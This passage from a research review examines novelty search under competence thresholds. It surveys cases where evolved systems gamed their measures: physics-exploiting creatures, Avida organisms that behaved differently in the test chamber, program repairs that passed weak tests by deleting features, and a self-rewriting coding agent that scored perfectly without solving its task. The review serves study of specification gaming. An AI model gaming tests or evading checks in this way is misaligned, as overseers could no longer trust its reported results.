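Later results were mixed. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2014), in *PMCNS*, concluded from two swarm tasks that the rising gate outperformed pure novelty search, conventional fitness-based search, and search that scored each candidate on a weighted sum of novelty and fitness. A year later, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, tested a median gate in six mazes, with 30 runs of each method in each maze, and called it "generally ineffective". An equally weighted sum of novelty and fitness solved the mazes significantly more often, as did a method that treats the two as separate objectives and looks for good trade-offs between them.

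The gate did better than pure novelty search in two mazes where moving closer to the goal usually meant progress along the correct route, but worse in two highly deceptive mazes, where a robot can be close to the goal and still in a dead end. Quality in all six mazes was measured as the distance from the robot's final position to the goal. When the route to the goal first leads away from it, robots that have started along that route score badly, and a gate set at the median rejects them.

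The simulator measured position as exactly here as in the 2010 experiments, but the criterion was different. The 2010 criterion, "inside the maze", allowed every useful intermediate position, while "closer to the goal than half the population" excluded some of them. It rejected robots that were needed as ancestors, which is the opposite error to a false pass. Raising a pass mark to keep out bad candidates can make this error more common.

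In the six-maze study, a significantly larger share of all the robots bred during a run solved the maze under the rising gate than under pure novelty search. This is a clear benefit for someone who wants a population with many working robots, but the gate made a run less likely to find even one solution to a deceptive maze.

### Do populations crowd at the gate?

The simulated-room experiment by Charity and colleagues is a more direct test of crowding, because it used a graded score and fixed gates. Evolution began with a room containing a bed, a toilet and a fridge. Removing any of these without a substitute killed the simulated person, so a mutation could easily produce a failing room.

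Without a gate, the population's average score dropped after the first generation and stayed low. With gates at 0.1 and 0.2, the average rose slowly, began to level off around generation 500 of 1,000, and ended at 0.139 and 0.162 respectively.

Crowding would make the average level off, but so would a steady supply of failing rooms, which count as 0. The population average equals the share of rooms that pass multiplied by the average score of those rooms, so the final averages fit several quite different situations:

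| If this share of rooms passes | Average score of passing rooms, gate at 0.1 | Average score of passing rooms, gate at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.41 |

With the threshold at 0.2, no more than 81% of rooms can have passed, since every passing room scores at least 0.2. If the share was close to 81%, nearly every passing room scored just about 0.2. If it was 40%, the typical passing room scored about 0.4, and there was little crowding near the threshold.

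The published pseudocode for the search makes the lower shares more plausible. In it, the search breeds about half of each new generation from rooms in the archive and the rest from rooms picked at random from the current population, with no check on their scores. If the gated versions bred rooms in the same way, failing rooms would have kept producing offspring throughout the run. Many rooms would then have failed in every generation, and those that passed would have scored well above the threshold. A count of rooms at each score would show the actual shares, but Charity and colleagues reported only averages and best scores.

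A rising gate provides an indirect test of whether the population sits exactly at the gate. When v is the median, the gate can rise only if more than half of the population scores above it, so it would stop if every passing candidate scored exactly at the gate. The gates in the swarm experiments did rise, so a good part of the population must have been above them, at least while they were rising. Together, novelty and random variation kept producing swarms that scored above the gate. In the charging task, the 2013 paper's maps of the explored behaviours also show the gated search shifting effort from swarms with few survivors to swarms with many. These observations rule out a population stuck exactly at the gate, but a population could still stay fairly close to a slowly rising one.

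The predator and prey experiments in *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* include a held-out test of quality, which the others lack. During the search, each robot's score came from contests with ten opponents drawn from earlier champions of its own run, and the minimal criterion was the median score of the current generation. Afterwards, the best robots from each run competed in a tournament against the best opponents from all runs of every method, so most of their opponents came from other runs.

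| Selection method | Prey caught by the best predators | Escapes by the best prey | Coverage of good predator behaviours | Coverage of good prey behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 88% | 50% | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Novelty only | 87% | 37% | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Novelty with a median gate | 91% | 48% | 0.70 | 0.59 |

The coverage figures measure how evenly a run explored the regions of behaviour that contain reasonably good robots. The gated search matched or exceeded novelty search on this measure, and its prey were almost as good as those selected on fitness alone. Its predators were slightly better than fitness-selected ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

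The tournament should have revealed whether the gate had mainly produced robots that exploited quirks of the ten opponents they faced, and there was no sign of this. But the researchers entered only the best robots from each run, chosen by their success against opponents from the same run, so the typical robot above the gate was not tested this way.

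## Evolved bodies and machines that exploit simulated physics

The maze gates depended on a robot's position, which the simulator tracked exactly. A simulator of moving bodies can only approximate their motion, by calculating the forces at short time steps and moving everything accordingly, with shortcuts where an exact calculation would be too slow. Errors in the simulation therefore also affect any gate based on speed or height.

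In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected 32 accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. Several of the accounts involve faulty physics. They were chosen from 90 submissions, so they show how such exploits work but not how often they occur.

### Creatures that gained free energy

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures built from connected blocks, with bodies and controllers evolving together. When he rewarded fast swimming, some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. His simulator calculated motion by Euler's method, which in its simplest form is

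new position = old position + velocity × h

new velocity = old velocity + acceleration × h

where h is the length of a time step. The method treats velocity and acceleration as constant within each step. This is nearly true of slow movements but badly wrong for a part that reverses direction every few steps.

A simulated weight bouncing on a frictionless spring can gain energy, whereas a real one would keep the same energy forever. Under Euler's method, each step multiplies the weight's energy by 1 + (ωh)², where ω is the rate of bouncing in radians per second and h is the length of the step in seconds. If ωh is 0.01, the weight gains about 6% in energy with each bounce. If it bounces ten times as fast with the same step length, it gains about 87%. Sims's simulator was more complicated, but fast motion also made errors accumulate there, and the twitching creatures used those errors to swim.

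Creatures that Sims rewarded for jumping exploited a different fault, in the code that handled collisions. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the resulting error threw it into the air.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved the shapes of soft robots made of small cells. Their exploit had several stages:

1. To save computing time, the simulator set the length of the time step from the number of cells. It treated large bodies as less stable and gave them shorter steps.
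2. The search arrived at bodies with only a few cells, which the simulator gave long steps.
3. During a long step, the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected any contact.
4. The simulator corrected this impossible position by pushing the cells upwards.
5. Repeated pushes made the robot vibrate and drift quickly across the ground, using energy that it had not supplied.

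For example, a cell moving down at 1 metre per second sinks 1 millimetre in a 1-millisecond time step, but 1 centimetre in a 10-millisecond step.

### Zero force and overlapping atoms

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the equipment that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on them. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but it produced nearly perfect scores almost at once, even for heavy bombers. When a force was too large for the computer to store, the number rolled over to zero, as a five-digit mileage counter goes from 99,999 to 00,000. The simulator therefore recorded some of the most violent braking as the gentlest possible.

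William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow cages called buckyballs. The score came from a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. The search found a very low energy by placing all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the next results, which also had very low energies, broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

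### Which repairs worked

Lehman and colleagues report what followed several other repairs, though not how Feldt dealt with the overflow. In one case, robots in the video game *NERO* used a bug in the game engine to wiggle up vertical walls. In another, Peter Krcah rewarded simulated creatures for the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then switched to scoring the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some creatures became long poles with a heavy head. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole high into the air, scoring nearly ten times as much as the earlier jumpers.

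*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer series of repairs in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The hiders first won by running away forever across an endless plain, carrying a wall behind them.

| Search | Repair | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's swimmers and jumpers | Fixed the motion and collision faults | Creatures found many ways of moving that obeyed physics |
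| Cheney's soft robots | More damping on contact with the ground, a larger minimum size, a different time-step rule | No further exploit reported |
| *NERO* robots | Fixed the wall-climbing bug | Robots walked round the walls |
| Krcah's jumpers | Measured the height of the lowest block | Creatures somersaulted instead of jumping |
| Punch's carbon atoms | Forbade atoms to overlap | Results broke another physical law |
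| Hide-and-seek | Enclosed the arena and penalised leaving it | Seekers rode on top of boxes, and hiders pushed ramps out through the walls |

The successful repairs count against step 3 of the relocation claim, which says that any replacement gate will also be exploited. They are weak evidence, though, because researchers usually stop looking for exploits once the results look right. No one kept searching Sims's repaired simulator for as long as possible to look for more.

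Some searches may have succeeded where others failed partly because their task was easier to do properly. Simulated blocks can swim or crawl in many legitimate ways, so once Sims had closed the shortcuts, the search could soon find one of these. Most arrangements of carbon atoms are physically absurd, and a model that people have tested on ordinary arrangements may be wrong about a great many of the others. If so, forbidding one arrangement that exploits the model's errors still leaves the search many more.

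### From maximising a score to passing a gate

All these searches rewarded a higher score, and none combined a competence threshold with a reward for novelty. They therefore offer only indirect evidence about whether such a threshold removes a misspecified objective or only moves it, and some parts of that inference are much safer than others.

The safest conclusion is that an exploit that outscores every legitimate design will also pass any minimum score that a legitimate design can meet. For example, a minimum speed that admits ordinary swimmers will also admit a creature that twitches its way to an impossible speed. A maximum speed might exclude that creature, but only if the designer knows roughly how fast a legitimate swimmer can go. An ordinary threshold on the same score would therefore wrongly accept the exploits that maximising searches find.

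It is less certain that novelty search would collect many of these exploits. Faulty physics often produces unusual behaviour, but how much of it counts as new depends on the behaviour description. If the description includes speed, twitching swimmers can fill cells that swimmers that don't exploit the physics could never reach. Carbon atoms piled on one point always have the same shape, so a description based on shape puts them all in one cell. If Feldt had described each design by the peak force on the aircraft, every design whose force overflowed to zero would also have landed in one cell.

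The risk is greater when the gate and the behaviour description depend on the same faulty calculation. One of Cheney's robots moved further because the simulator pushed it out of the ground. If a gate required a minimum distance and novelty depended on where the robot finished, that false push could both get the robot through the gate and make it count as novel.

A search can also exploit the novelty measure itself. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Peter Whidden trained to play *Pokémon Red*, rewarding it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before. The agent stayed beside some animated water and flowers, where the picture kept changing. Whidden raised the amount by which a screen had to differ to earn the reward, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. Because the fault was in the novelty measure, a competence threshold would not necessarily have removed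 it.

A gate removes the incentive to push an exploit to its extreme. In Sims's simulator, slightly faster twitching could produce a slightly higher speed, so a search that rewarded speed could improve the exploit gradually. A gated search would reach very fast twitching only through chance mutations, or because the behaviour description included speed. Exploits that need much refinement are therefore less likely under a gate. Feldt's exploit needed almost none, since it appeared near the start of the search, so a gated search would probably have found it too.

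This advantage can also make exploits harder to detect, because extreme scores often alert researchers to them. Feldt became suspicious because the brakes were nearly perfect so early in the search, and the tenfold improvement in his jumpers surprised Krcah. A gated search does not reward scores above the threshold, so a false pass may look like any other candidate that just cleared it.

### Exploits in searches that rewarded variety

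Cully and Mouret (2013) provide more direct evidence in *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*. They used a form of novelty search with local competition to build a repertoire of controllers that each take a six-legged robot to a different place. Novelty depended on where the robot finished after three seconds. Among controllers that reached similar places, the search preferred those that left the robot facing along its path.

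Most controllers in the simulated repertoires did this well. The poor ones lay either far from the start or directly to the robot's sides, which it could reach only by turning very sharply. Cully and Mouret report that most of the controllers there used inaccuracies in the simulator to make movements that a real robot could not.

This fits step 2 of the relocation claim, that pressure for variety gathers candidates where the gate measures badly. The search kept trying to reach new places, and controllers sometimes exploited faulty physics to reach places they could not get to by normal walking. But these regions also held fewer controllers than the rest, so the exploits stayed at the edges of the archive. The search had no gate, and Cully and Mouret did not count exploits among randomly chosen controllers, so we can't tell from this result how much of the problem came from rewarding novelty.

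Ordinary novelty search, which never replaced a controller in its archive with a better one, covered a larger area than their own method, which did. One explanation they suggest is that replacement shrinks the archive, because a better controller slightly further in can displace one at the border. If the exploits lie mostly near the border, replacement may remove some of them as a side effect, though the experiment did not test this.

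A search can produce unusual behaviour without exploiting faulty physics. Lehman and colleagues recount a later experiment in which the same type of robot had to walk as fast as possible. MAP-Elites sorted its gaits by the share of time each foot spent on the ground. The researchers assumed that no gait could fill the cell in which none of the six feet ever touched the ground, but the search found a robot that turned onto its back and walked on its elbows. The gait met the request as written. Whether it is a false pass depends on whether the designer wanted fast movement or walking on feet.

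Dharna and colleagues describe a similar result for a simulated humanoid, in which a gate seems to have helped. Simulations of walking usually end a trial when the robot's torso drops below a set height, which works as a gate because a fallen robot can earn nothing more. Batra and colleagues removed the height limit and searched for gaits that differed in how long each foot touched the ground. The robot immediately fell over and learned to slide along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. The height limit would have kept this gait out of the search's results, which would suit a designer who wanted upright walking but not one who wanted any effective way of moving.

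### Predicting where the simulator is wrong

Controllers that do well in simulation often do badly on a real robot, which roboticists call the reality gap. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, measured this gap for a four-legged robot whose gait depended on only two numbers. They ran ten searches in simulation that rewarded the distance covered in 10 seconds. The best controllers travelled an average of 1,294 millimetres in simulation and 411 millimetres on the real robot, where the standard deviation was 425 millimetres.

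Because only two numbers varied, 5,500 tests in simulation and 5,500 on the robot were enough to map the whole range of gaits. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one important one. The high-performing regions of the two maps overlapped in only a small zone.

This comes close to showing what a gated search would collect. Mouret and colleagues counted a gait as good if it covered more than 900 millimetres, which was comparable to hand-tuned gaits. A gate at 900 millimetres in the simulator would pass the good gaits in the overlap, along with large groups of gaits that fail on the real robot. If the behaviour description were the same two numbers, a search for variety would spread over all the gaits that pass. Choosing at random among them would do much the same, so in this case the false passes would come from the gate and not from the reward for novelty.

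Their remedy, the transferability approach, accepts that the simulator will always have faults and tries to learn where they are. It works as follows:

1. The search runs each candidate in simulation and records the distance it covers, its average height and its final heading.
2. Every 20 generations, the researchers test one candidate on the real robot. They choose the one that differs most from the rest of the population, and measure how far its real path departs from its simulated path.
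3. From these tests, the program learns to predict the mismatch for candidates that nobody has tested.
4. The search looks for candidates that travel far in simulation and have a small predicted mismatch.
5. At the end, the researchers pick the candidate that travels furthest in simulation among those whose predicted match meets a pass mark.

The last step also filters candidates by predicted realism. The second step partly reverses the usual danger of novelty, because it checks the candidates that differ from the others.

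Predicting the mismatch between simulation and reality can be easier than predicting how far the real robot will walk. The program can do it without learning the physics of legs and floors. A simple rule may be enough, such as distrusting any gait with very rapid movements or any robot that appears to leap high off the ground.

According to Cully and Mouret's summary, the approach used 11 real tests to produce a gait that covered 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres on the robot. The gap between simulation and reality shrank from 88 centimetres to 10, and the real robot went more than two and a half times as far. Mouret and colleagues found that the approach also beat searching directly on the robot with 20 tests and adjusting a simulated solution on the robot afterwards. The best gaits available covered about 1.5 metres both in simulation and in reality, so staying where the simulator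 was reliable sacrificed some performance.

The predicted mismatch can also be wrong, so in one sense the error has moved again. But the error is now much smaller, which counts against the claim that it only moves. This is limited evidence, though, because the robot had only two numbers to vary and the search needed just one good gait.

Cully and Mouret tried the approach with a search for variety on their physical six-legged robot. Controllers in the archive competed on quality only if their predicted match was above a threshold. Below it, the controller with the better predicted match won. Each run used 60 real tests and took about two and a half hours, and the median run produced 375 controllers. For each of the five runs, they then divided the area around the robot into 30 parts and tested the controller with the best predicted match in each part.

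The median distance between the simulated and the real finishing points was 13.5 centimetres, for walks of roughly 20 to 60 centimetres. Three quarters of the tested controllers finished within 20 centimetres of the simulated point. Every run also included some very large errors, in regions where the predictor was wrong. Cully and Mouret estimated that 100 to 150 controllers in a typical repertoire were usable. They compared their method with learning one controller at a time, not with a repertoire evolved without the predictor, so the experiment does not show how many false passes the predictor prevented.

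### Testing variety on physical robots

A designer can leave the simulator's errors in the archive and let the robot reject bad candidates when it needs a behaviour. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) used MAP-Elites to build maps of about 13,000 simulated gaits for a six-legged robot, using 40 million simulated evaluations per map. The robot treated the simulated speeds as uncertain predictions. It tried a promising gait, measured its real speed, then adjusted the predictions for that gait and similar ones. It stopped once a gait's measured speed was at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

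The 240 experiments covered six conditions, including missing and broken legs. The undamaged robot reached a median speed of 0.32 metres per second after a median of 3 trials, compared with 0.24 for a hand-designed standard gait. In the four conditions with structural damage, median speeds ranged from 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, compared with about 0.04 for the standard gait. Finding a new gait took a median of 8 trials, or about a minute.

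The robot tried only a few of the 13,000 gaits, so these results don't show that most of them worked on it. If the first gait it tried had performed as the simulator predicted, the search would have stopped after one trial. A gait that passed in simulation but failed on the robot took about eight seconds to test, and the variety in the map gave the robot others to try. Such failures would be a much more serious problem for someone who planned to use all the gaits untested.

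The physical test also had a fault. The robot used an onboard camera to estimate how far it had travelled, and when damage made it flip over, the estimate could be wrong by several metres in either direction. An overestimate that large would have made a useless gait look like the best one. Cully and colleagues therefore counted any reading below zero or above two metres as zero. An upper limit works here because they knew roughly how far the robot could walk in five seconds.

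Other researchers have moved the whole search onto the robot. *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning* (2023) describes a four-legged robot that builds its repertoire through real trials, without human help. This keeps the simulator's errors out of the results, but each trial takes real time.

Improving the simulator is the other option. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues, 2025) compared two simulators in a pure novelty search for the behaviours of eight small wheeled robots. One simulator had hardly any corrections based on the real robots. The other accounted for friction, the speeds at which the robots could sense each other reliably, and a bumper the researchers had added to the robots. A person discarded controllers that produced no collective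 behaviour, and the researchers tried the rest on real robots.

| | Uncorrected simulator | Corrected simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers tried on real robots | 18 | 30 |
| Worked at the first attempt | 4 | about 20 |
| Worked within three attempts | 5 | 27 |

Half of the 30 controllers came from searches with a different behaviour description. The other 15 came from searches with the same description as the uncorrected runs, and all of them worked within three attempts. Two kinds of behaviour appeared only in the uncorrected simulator. In one, the robots slid along the walls, which real friction prevents. In the other, they circled as a group and slipped past one another in head-on collisions, which real robots can't easily do.

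This is the clearest case of a novelty search collecting behaviours that depended on faulty physics, and of a repair that worked. The search still rewarded only novelty, but the repaired simulator no longer allowed the impossible behaviours. But each controller consisted of only four numbers, so the search had little room to find subtler faults. A search over complete bodies, like Sims's, would be a much harder test of the repair.

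More recent work shows that skills learned in simulation can transfer well to real robots when people choose the skills. *CopyQuad* (2026) trains a simulated four-legged robot to copy movements from video, while randomly varying physical properties such as motor strength. Five behaviours transferred to a real ANYmal-D robot without further training, at speeds about 10% below those in simulation. One of them, holding out a paw, lasted longer on the real robot, because the simulated robot sometimes fell when its motors were set weaker than the real ones ever were. A gate based on that simulation could have rejected a usable behaviour, so making a simulator harsher to keep out exploits can also exclude good candidates. The training did not reward the robot for finding movements unlike the others, so the good transfer is weak evidence of what a novelty reward would have found.

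A test on real hardware can measure the wrong thing, even though real physics cannot contain a programming error. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which Bird and Layzell evolved electronic circuits to produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but its signal turned out to fluctuate rapidly. It was acting as a radio receiver, amplifying signals from nearby computers that stayed steady for the two thousandths of a second that the test lasted. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Adrian Thompson in which an evolved circuit told two signals apart, but only at the temperature of the laboratory and on the chip used in the search. Both circuits would have passed the same tests again in the same room. A longer sample would probably have revealed the first circuit's fluctuations, and trying Thompson's circuit on a second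 chip would have revealed that it depended on the original one.

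## Programs that evolved to pass their tests

A simulator only approximates physics, but a test of a computer program can be exact, because the program either produces the required output or doesn't. The test still covers only a few inputs on one occasion, and the program may behave differently at other times.

### Digital organisms that slowed down when tested

Charles Ofria, director of the Digital Evolution Laboratory at Michigan State University, ran into this problem with Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves and mutate. Avida feeds these "digital organisms" numbers and speeds up the reproduction of those that process the numbers in useful ways (Discover magazine, 2005).

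Ofria was studying evolution under high mutation rates. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* explains that the fastest replicator doesn't always win in those conditions, because selection favours groups of related genotypes with the highest average replication rate. To study resistance to mutation by itself, Ofria wanted to stop the organisms from evolving to replicate faster. According to Lehman and colleagues, he made Avida pause at every mutation, run the mutant in an isolated test chamber, and delete it if it replicated faster than its parent.

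Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the chamber always supplied the same input numbers. Some mutants happened to contain code that stopped them replicating when they received those numbers. They didn't need to know they were being tested to escape deletion this way. Outside the chamber they replicated faster than their parents, and their descendants spread.

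Ofria then gave the chamber random inputs, drawn the same way as in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising, because some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped them up.

Suppose an ordinary organism leaves 10 copies in a given period, and one that always performs a task leaves 20. The test catches the second organism. An organism that performs the task half the time has a 50% chance of not performing it during the test, and if it survives, it leaves 15 copies on average. Avida tested only mutants, so exact copies of a survivor were never tested. If a fifth of the 15 copies are mutants and half of those fail, 13.5 remain, which is still well above 10. With these figures, the advantage disappears only if at least two thirds of the copies are mutants.

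Each of these passes was lucky, but the organisms inherited the tendency to perform the task only sometimes, so lucky passes recurred in every generation. Testing each mutant five times would reduce the advantage of this tendency but not eliminate it. An organism that performed the task half the time would pass 1 time in 32 instead of 1 in 2, but one that performed it a tenth of the time would still pass 59% of the time and leave 11 copies.

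Random inputs work better when a candidate has to succeed consistently, whereas a mutant in Avida had to get through the chamber only once. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to learn which foods were poisonous. Food and poison always alternated, and the networks evolved to switch their answer each time, regardless of what they were shown. Randomising the order solved the problem, because a network that simply alternated could no longer be right every time.

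In 2005 Ofria told Discover that he could not get the organisms to stop adapting. The method that eventually worked was to track replication rates along each line of descent and eliminate any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. The check ran in the organism's normal environment, so there was no separate test to detect. The organism that performed its task half the time would now be recorded as leaving 15 copies where its ancestors had left 10. An organism could still pass by replicating more slowly, but it then had to be slow in its normal environment, which was all Ofria wanted.

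This is a good counterexample to step 3 of the relocation claim, that every replacement gate fails. But it depended on Ofria being able to directly measure what he cared about, which is unusual. The experiment provides little evidence about step 2, which concerns the pressure for variety, because Avida rewarded speed, which the gate prohibited, and did not reward programs for being different.

### Repairs that passed the tests but were wrong

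Automated program repair searches for a change to a faulty program that makes it pass a set of tests. GenProg is one of the best-known systems. The survey *Program Repair* (2022) explains that GenProg keeps a population of altered programs. GenProg deletes statements or copies them from elsewhere in the same program, and it combines parts of two altered programs to make a third. The more tests a program passes, the more offspring it is likely to have.

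Lehman and colleagues report that MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which the tests did not count as out of order. Another project limited the processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. A third experiment compared each program's output with target files. One candidate deleted the files, after which every candidate got a perfect score. In each case the researchers closed the loophole and eventually got working programs.

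We can't judge from these stories how common false passes are, but Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) counted them in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. Earlier work had credited GenProg with fixing 55 of 105 defects in real software and published 414 of its patches (proposed code changes). Only 110 of these produced the right outputs on the tests, and only 5, for 2 defects, were correct.

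The other 304 passed because of faults in the testing set-up. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, whatever its output. The test script for the programming language PHP was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a bad patch could break the script that tested it. The set-up also counted some crashes as passes.

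Of the 110 patches that did pass, 104 were equivalent to deleting functionality. Typically, one test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, so a patch could pass every test by removing the feature. Some patches for libtiff deleted a faulty safety check, which reopened a security hole that let an attacker run code remotely.

The evolutionary search probably did not cause this. Most of the faulty programs already passed every test but one, so the score gave GenProg almost no guidance, and Qi and colleagues note that such a search can easily become random. They compared GenProg with RSRepair, which searches at random, with the related system AE, and with Kali, a program they wrote that can only remove functionality. The last column below uses the measure of precision from *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025), which is the share of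 defects with a passing patch that also have a correct one.

| System | Defects attempted | Defects with a passing patch | Defects with a correct patch | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 | 11% |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 | 11% |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 | 11% |

RSRepair's higher figure means little, because RSRepair attempted fewer defects and repaired the same two as GenProg. A program that only deletes code did as well as the evolutionary search. Weak tests and a shortage of correct patches caused the false passes, and any method of choosing among the passing patches would have faced the same problems.

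Qi and colleagues then corrected the testing set-up, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and repeated every run that had produced one. GenProg found 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it found none. The number of wrong patches had fallen from 409 to 13 to 0, so here each repair of the testing reduced the error and did not simply move it. But no correct patches passed the final tests either. Better tests can't supply good patches that the search is unable to produce. Another project had found that its own, larger search space contained correct patches for 20 of the defects, and only 3 of those patches were within GenProg's reach.

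According to *An Analysis of the Search Spaces* (2016), wrong patches that pass the tests are so much more common than correct ones that systems like GenProg need information from outside the tests. Prophet, a later system, learned the features of successful human patches and used them to rank candidates. It found correct patches for 14 defects in a set where GenProg had found them for 2. Prophet resembles a quantilizer that draws on human behaviour, because both favour candidates similar to what people do. However, researchers mainly invested in stronger tests, according to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020). In the 2025 study of language models, two researchers still inspected every passing patch by hand.

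### Thousands of variants behind one set of tests

Results from working programs are much more encouraging. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) made random changes to 22 programs by copying, deleting or swapping pieces of code. On average, 36.8% of the changed programs still passed all their tests. They changed only code that at least one test ran. Changes to untested code would nearly always pass, and a search for variety could collect them endlessly.

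Weak tests explain part of the result. When a test for a sorting program checked only that it compiled and ran without crashing, 84.8% of variants passed. The image program tiff still passed its ten tests after 90.4% of changes to its compiled code, which suggests that those tests also checked very little. But even when the tests for small sorting programs ran every statement, more than 20% of variants passed.

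Schulte and colleagues inspected 35 passing variants of one sorting program by hand, and all sorted correctly. Some printed different spacing, and others did redundant work or changed internal values that never affected the result. If the 35 were a random sample, up to about 8% of the program's passing variants could still be wrong. By comparison, 95% of passing GenProg patches were wrong.

The starting points explain much of the difference. A small change to a working program often leaves it working, so correct variants are plentiful. GenProg started with a broken program and had to make failing tests pass, which is hard to do correctly but often easy to do by deleting the feature under test. The same kind of gate can therefore be adequate for varying something that works but almost useless for finding it.

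Some of the variants were better than the originals. The researchers planted five bugs in each of 11 programs, then generated 5,000 variants of each that passed the existing tests. Tests that played no part in choosing the variants showed that 8 of the 11 programs had at least one variant that avoided a planted bug. Variants avoided 12 of the 55 bugs altogether. Only about 0.4% of the variants avoided a bug, and most of those did so by changing code some distance from it.

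Other researchers have made such variants deliberately. *Tailored Source Code Transformations to Synthesize Computationally Diverse Program Variants* (2014) calls them "sosies", after the French word for a lookalike. A sosie must pass every test, and at least one test must run the part that changed. This is strictly a search for variety under a competence threshold, since the aim is to produce programs that compute differently and still pass.

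*DSpot* (2015) automatically extends the original tests to find which sosies behave differently. But a difference isn't necessarily a fault. Schulte and colleagues point out that tests strict enough to reject every variant that differs from the original would have rejected at least 29 of their 35 correct sorting programs.

Schulte and colleagues chose at random which passing variants to keep and gave no credit for being different, so their results are a useful baseline for testing step 2. In a further experiment, they made as many as 250 successive changes to a sorting program, keeping only variants that passed its tests at each stage. Later variants tolerated new changes better than earlier ones. But the researchers inspected by hand only those variants that were one change away from the original, so we don't know how many of the distant ones were correct.

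Novelty search has also been applied to program repair, beginning with *Novelty search for automatic bug repair* (Villanueva, Trujillo and Hernández, 2020). A follow-up article, *A Novel Approach For Search-Based Program Repair* (Trujillo, Villanueva and Hernandez, 2021), replaced GenProg's score with a reward for novelty and reported more repairs in total than standard GenProg. Rewarding novelty makes sense when all but one of the tests already pass, because novelty can still guide the search when the usual score can't.

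This is weaker evidence that novelty produced more correct repairs. Trujillo and colleagues used the ManyBugs benchmark, which includes libtiff, and Qi and colleagues had found in 2015 that its libtiff tests still ignored the program's output. A search that tries more varied patches would find more incorrect patches that pass such tests, as well as more real repairs. To test step 2, researchers would need to count the correct patches among those that pass, with and without the reward for novelty.

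### An archive of coding agents that rewrite themselves

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading, writing and running code. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with tests. At each step, an agent from the archive studies logs of its past attempts at coding tasks, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to make it. The underlying language model stays the same.

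To enter the archive, a new agent must compile and still be able to edit a given codebase. The system discards the rest. This threshold is very low, and a new agent doesn't have to be better than its parent or different from the others. Agents are more likely to become parents if they score better or have fewer working offspring, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance. Quality therefore depends much more on how the system chooses parents than on the threshold.

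After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of bug-fixing tasks from real software projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. Two of its ancestors had scored worse than their parents. A gate that required improvement at every step would have rejected both, just as the median gate rejected useful ancestors in the deceptive mazes. Zhang and colleagues tried a version with no archive, which always modified the latest agent that could still edit code. This version had nearly the same minimum requirement but did worse, so the benefit came from keeping many agents to build on.

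The archive's low gate would be hard to exploit usefully. An agent that somehow passed without being able to edit code could not produce modified versions of itself, so its line would end there. The benchmark score is more exposed, because it affects which agents reproduce. Zhang and colleagues checked it by moving the best agents to conditions that had played no part in the search:

| Test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
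|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the language model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the language model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Agent evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot (tasks in several programming languages) | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Agent evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The gains carried over in all four cases, though the last gain was small, so most of the improvement was probably real. In a separate run with a different goal, however, one agent earned a perfect score without solving the problem the score was supposed to measure.

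Later systems have changed how the search chooses which agents to build on and how much of themselves agents can rewrite. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on all of an agent's descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents cannot edit the rules for entering the archive and choosing parents. Hyperagents, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), also lets agents edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. If a system let agents edit its entry test too, an agent could weaken that test, as some of the PHP patches did by breaking the software that ran their tests.

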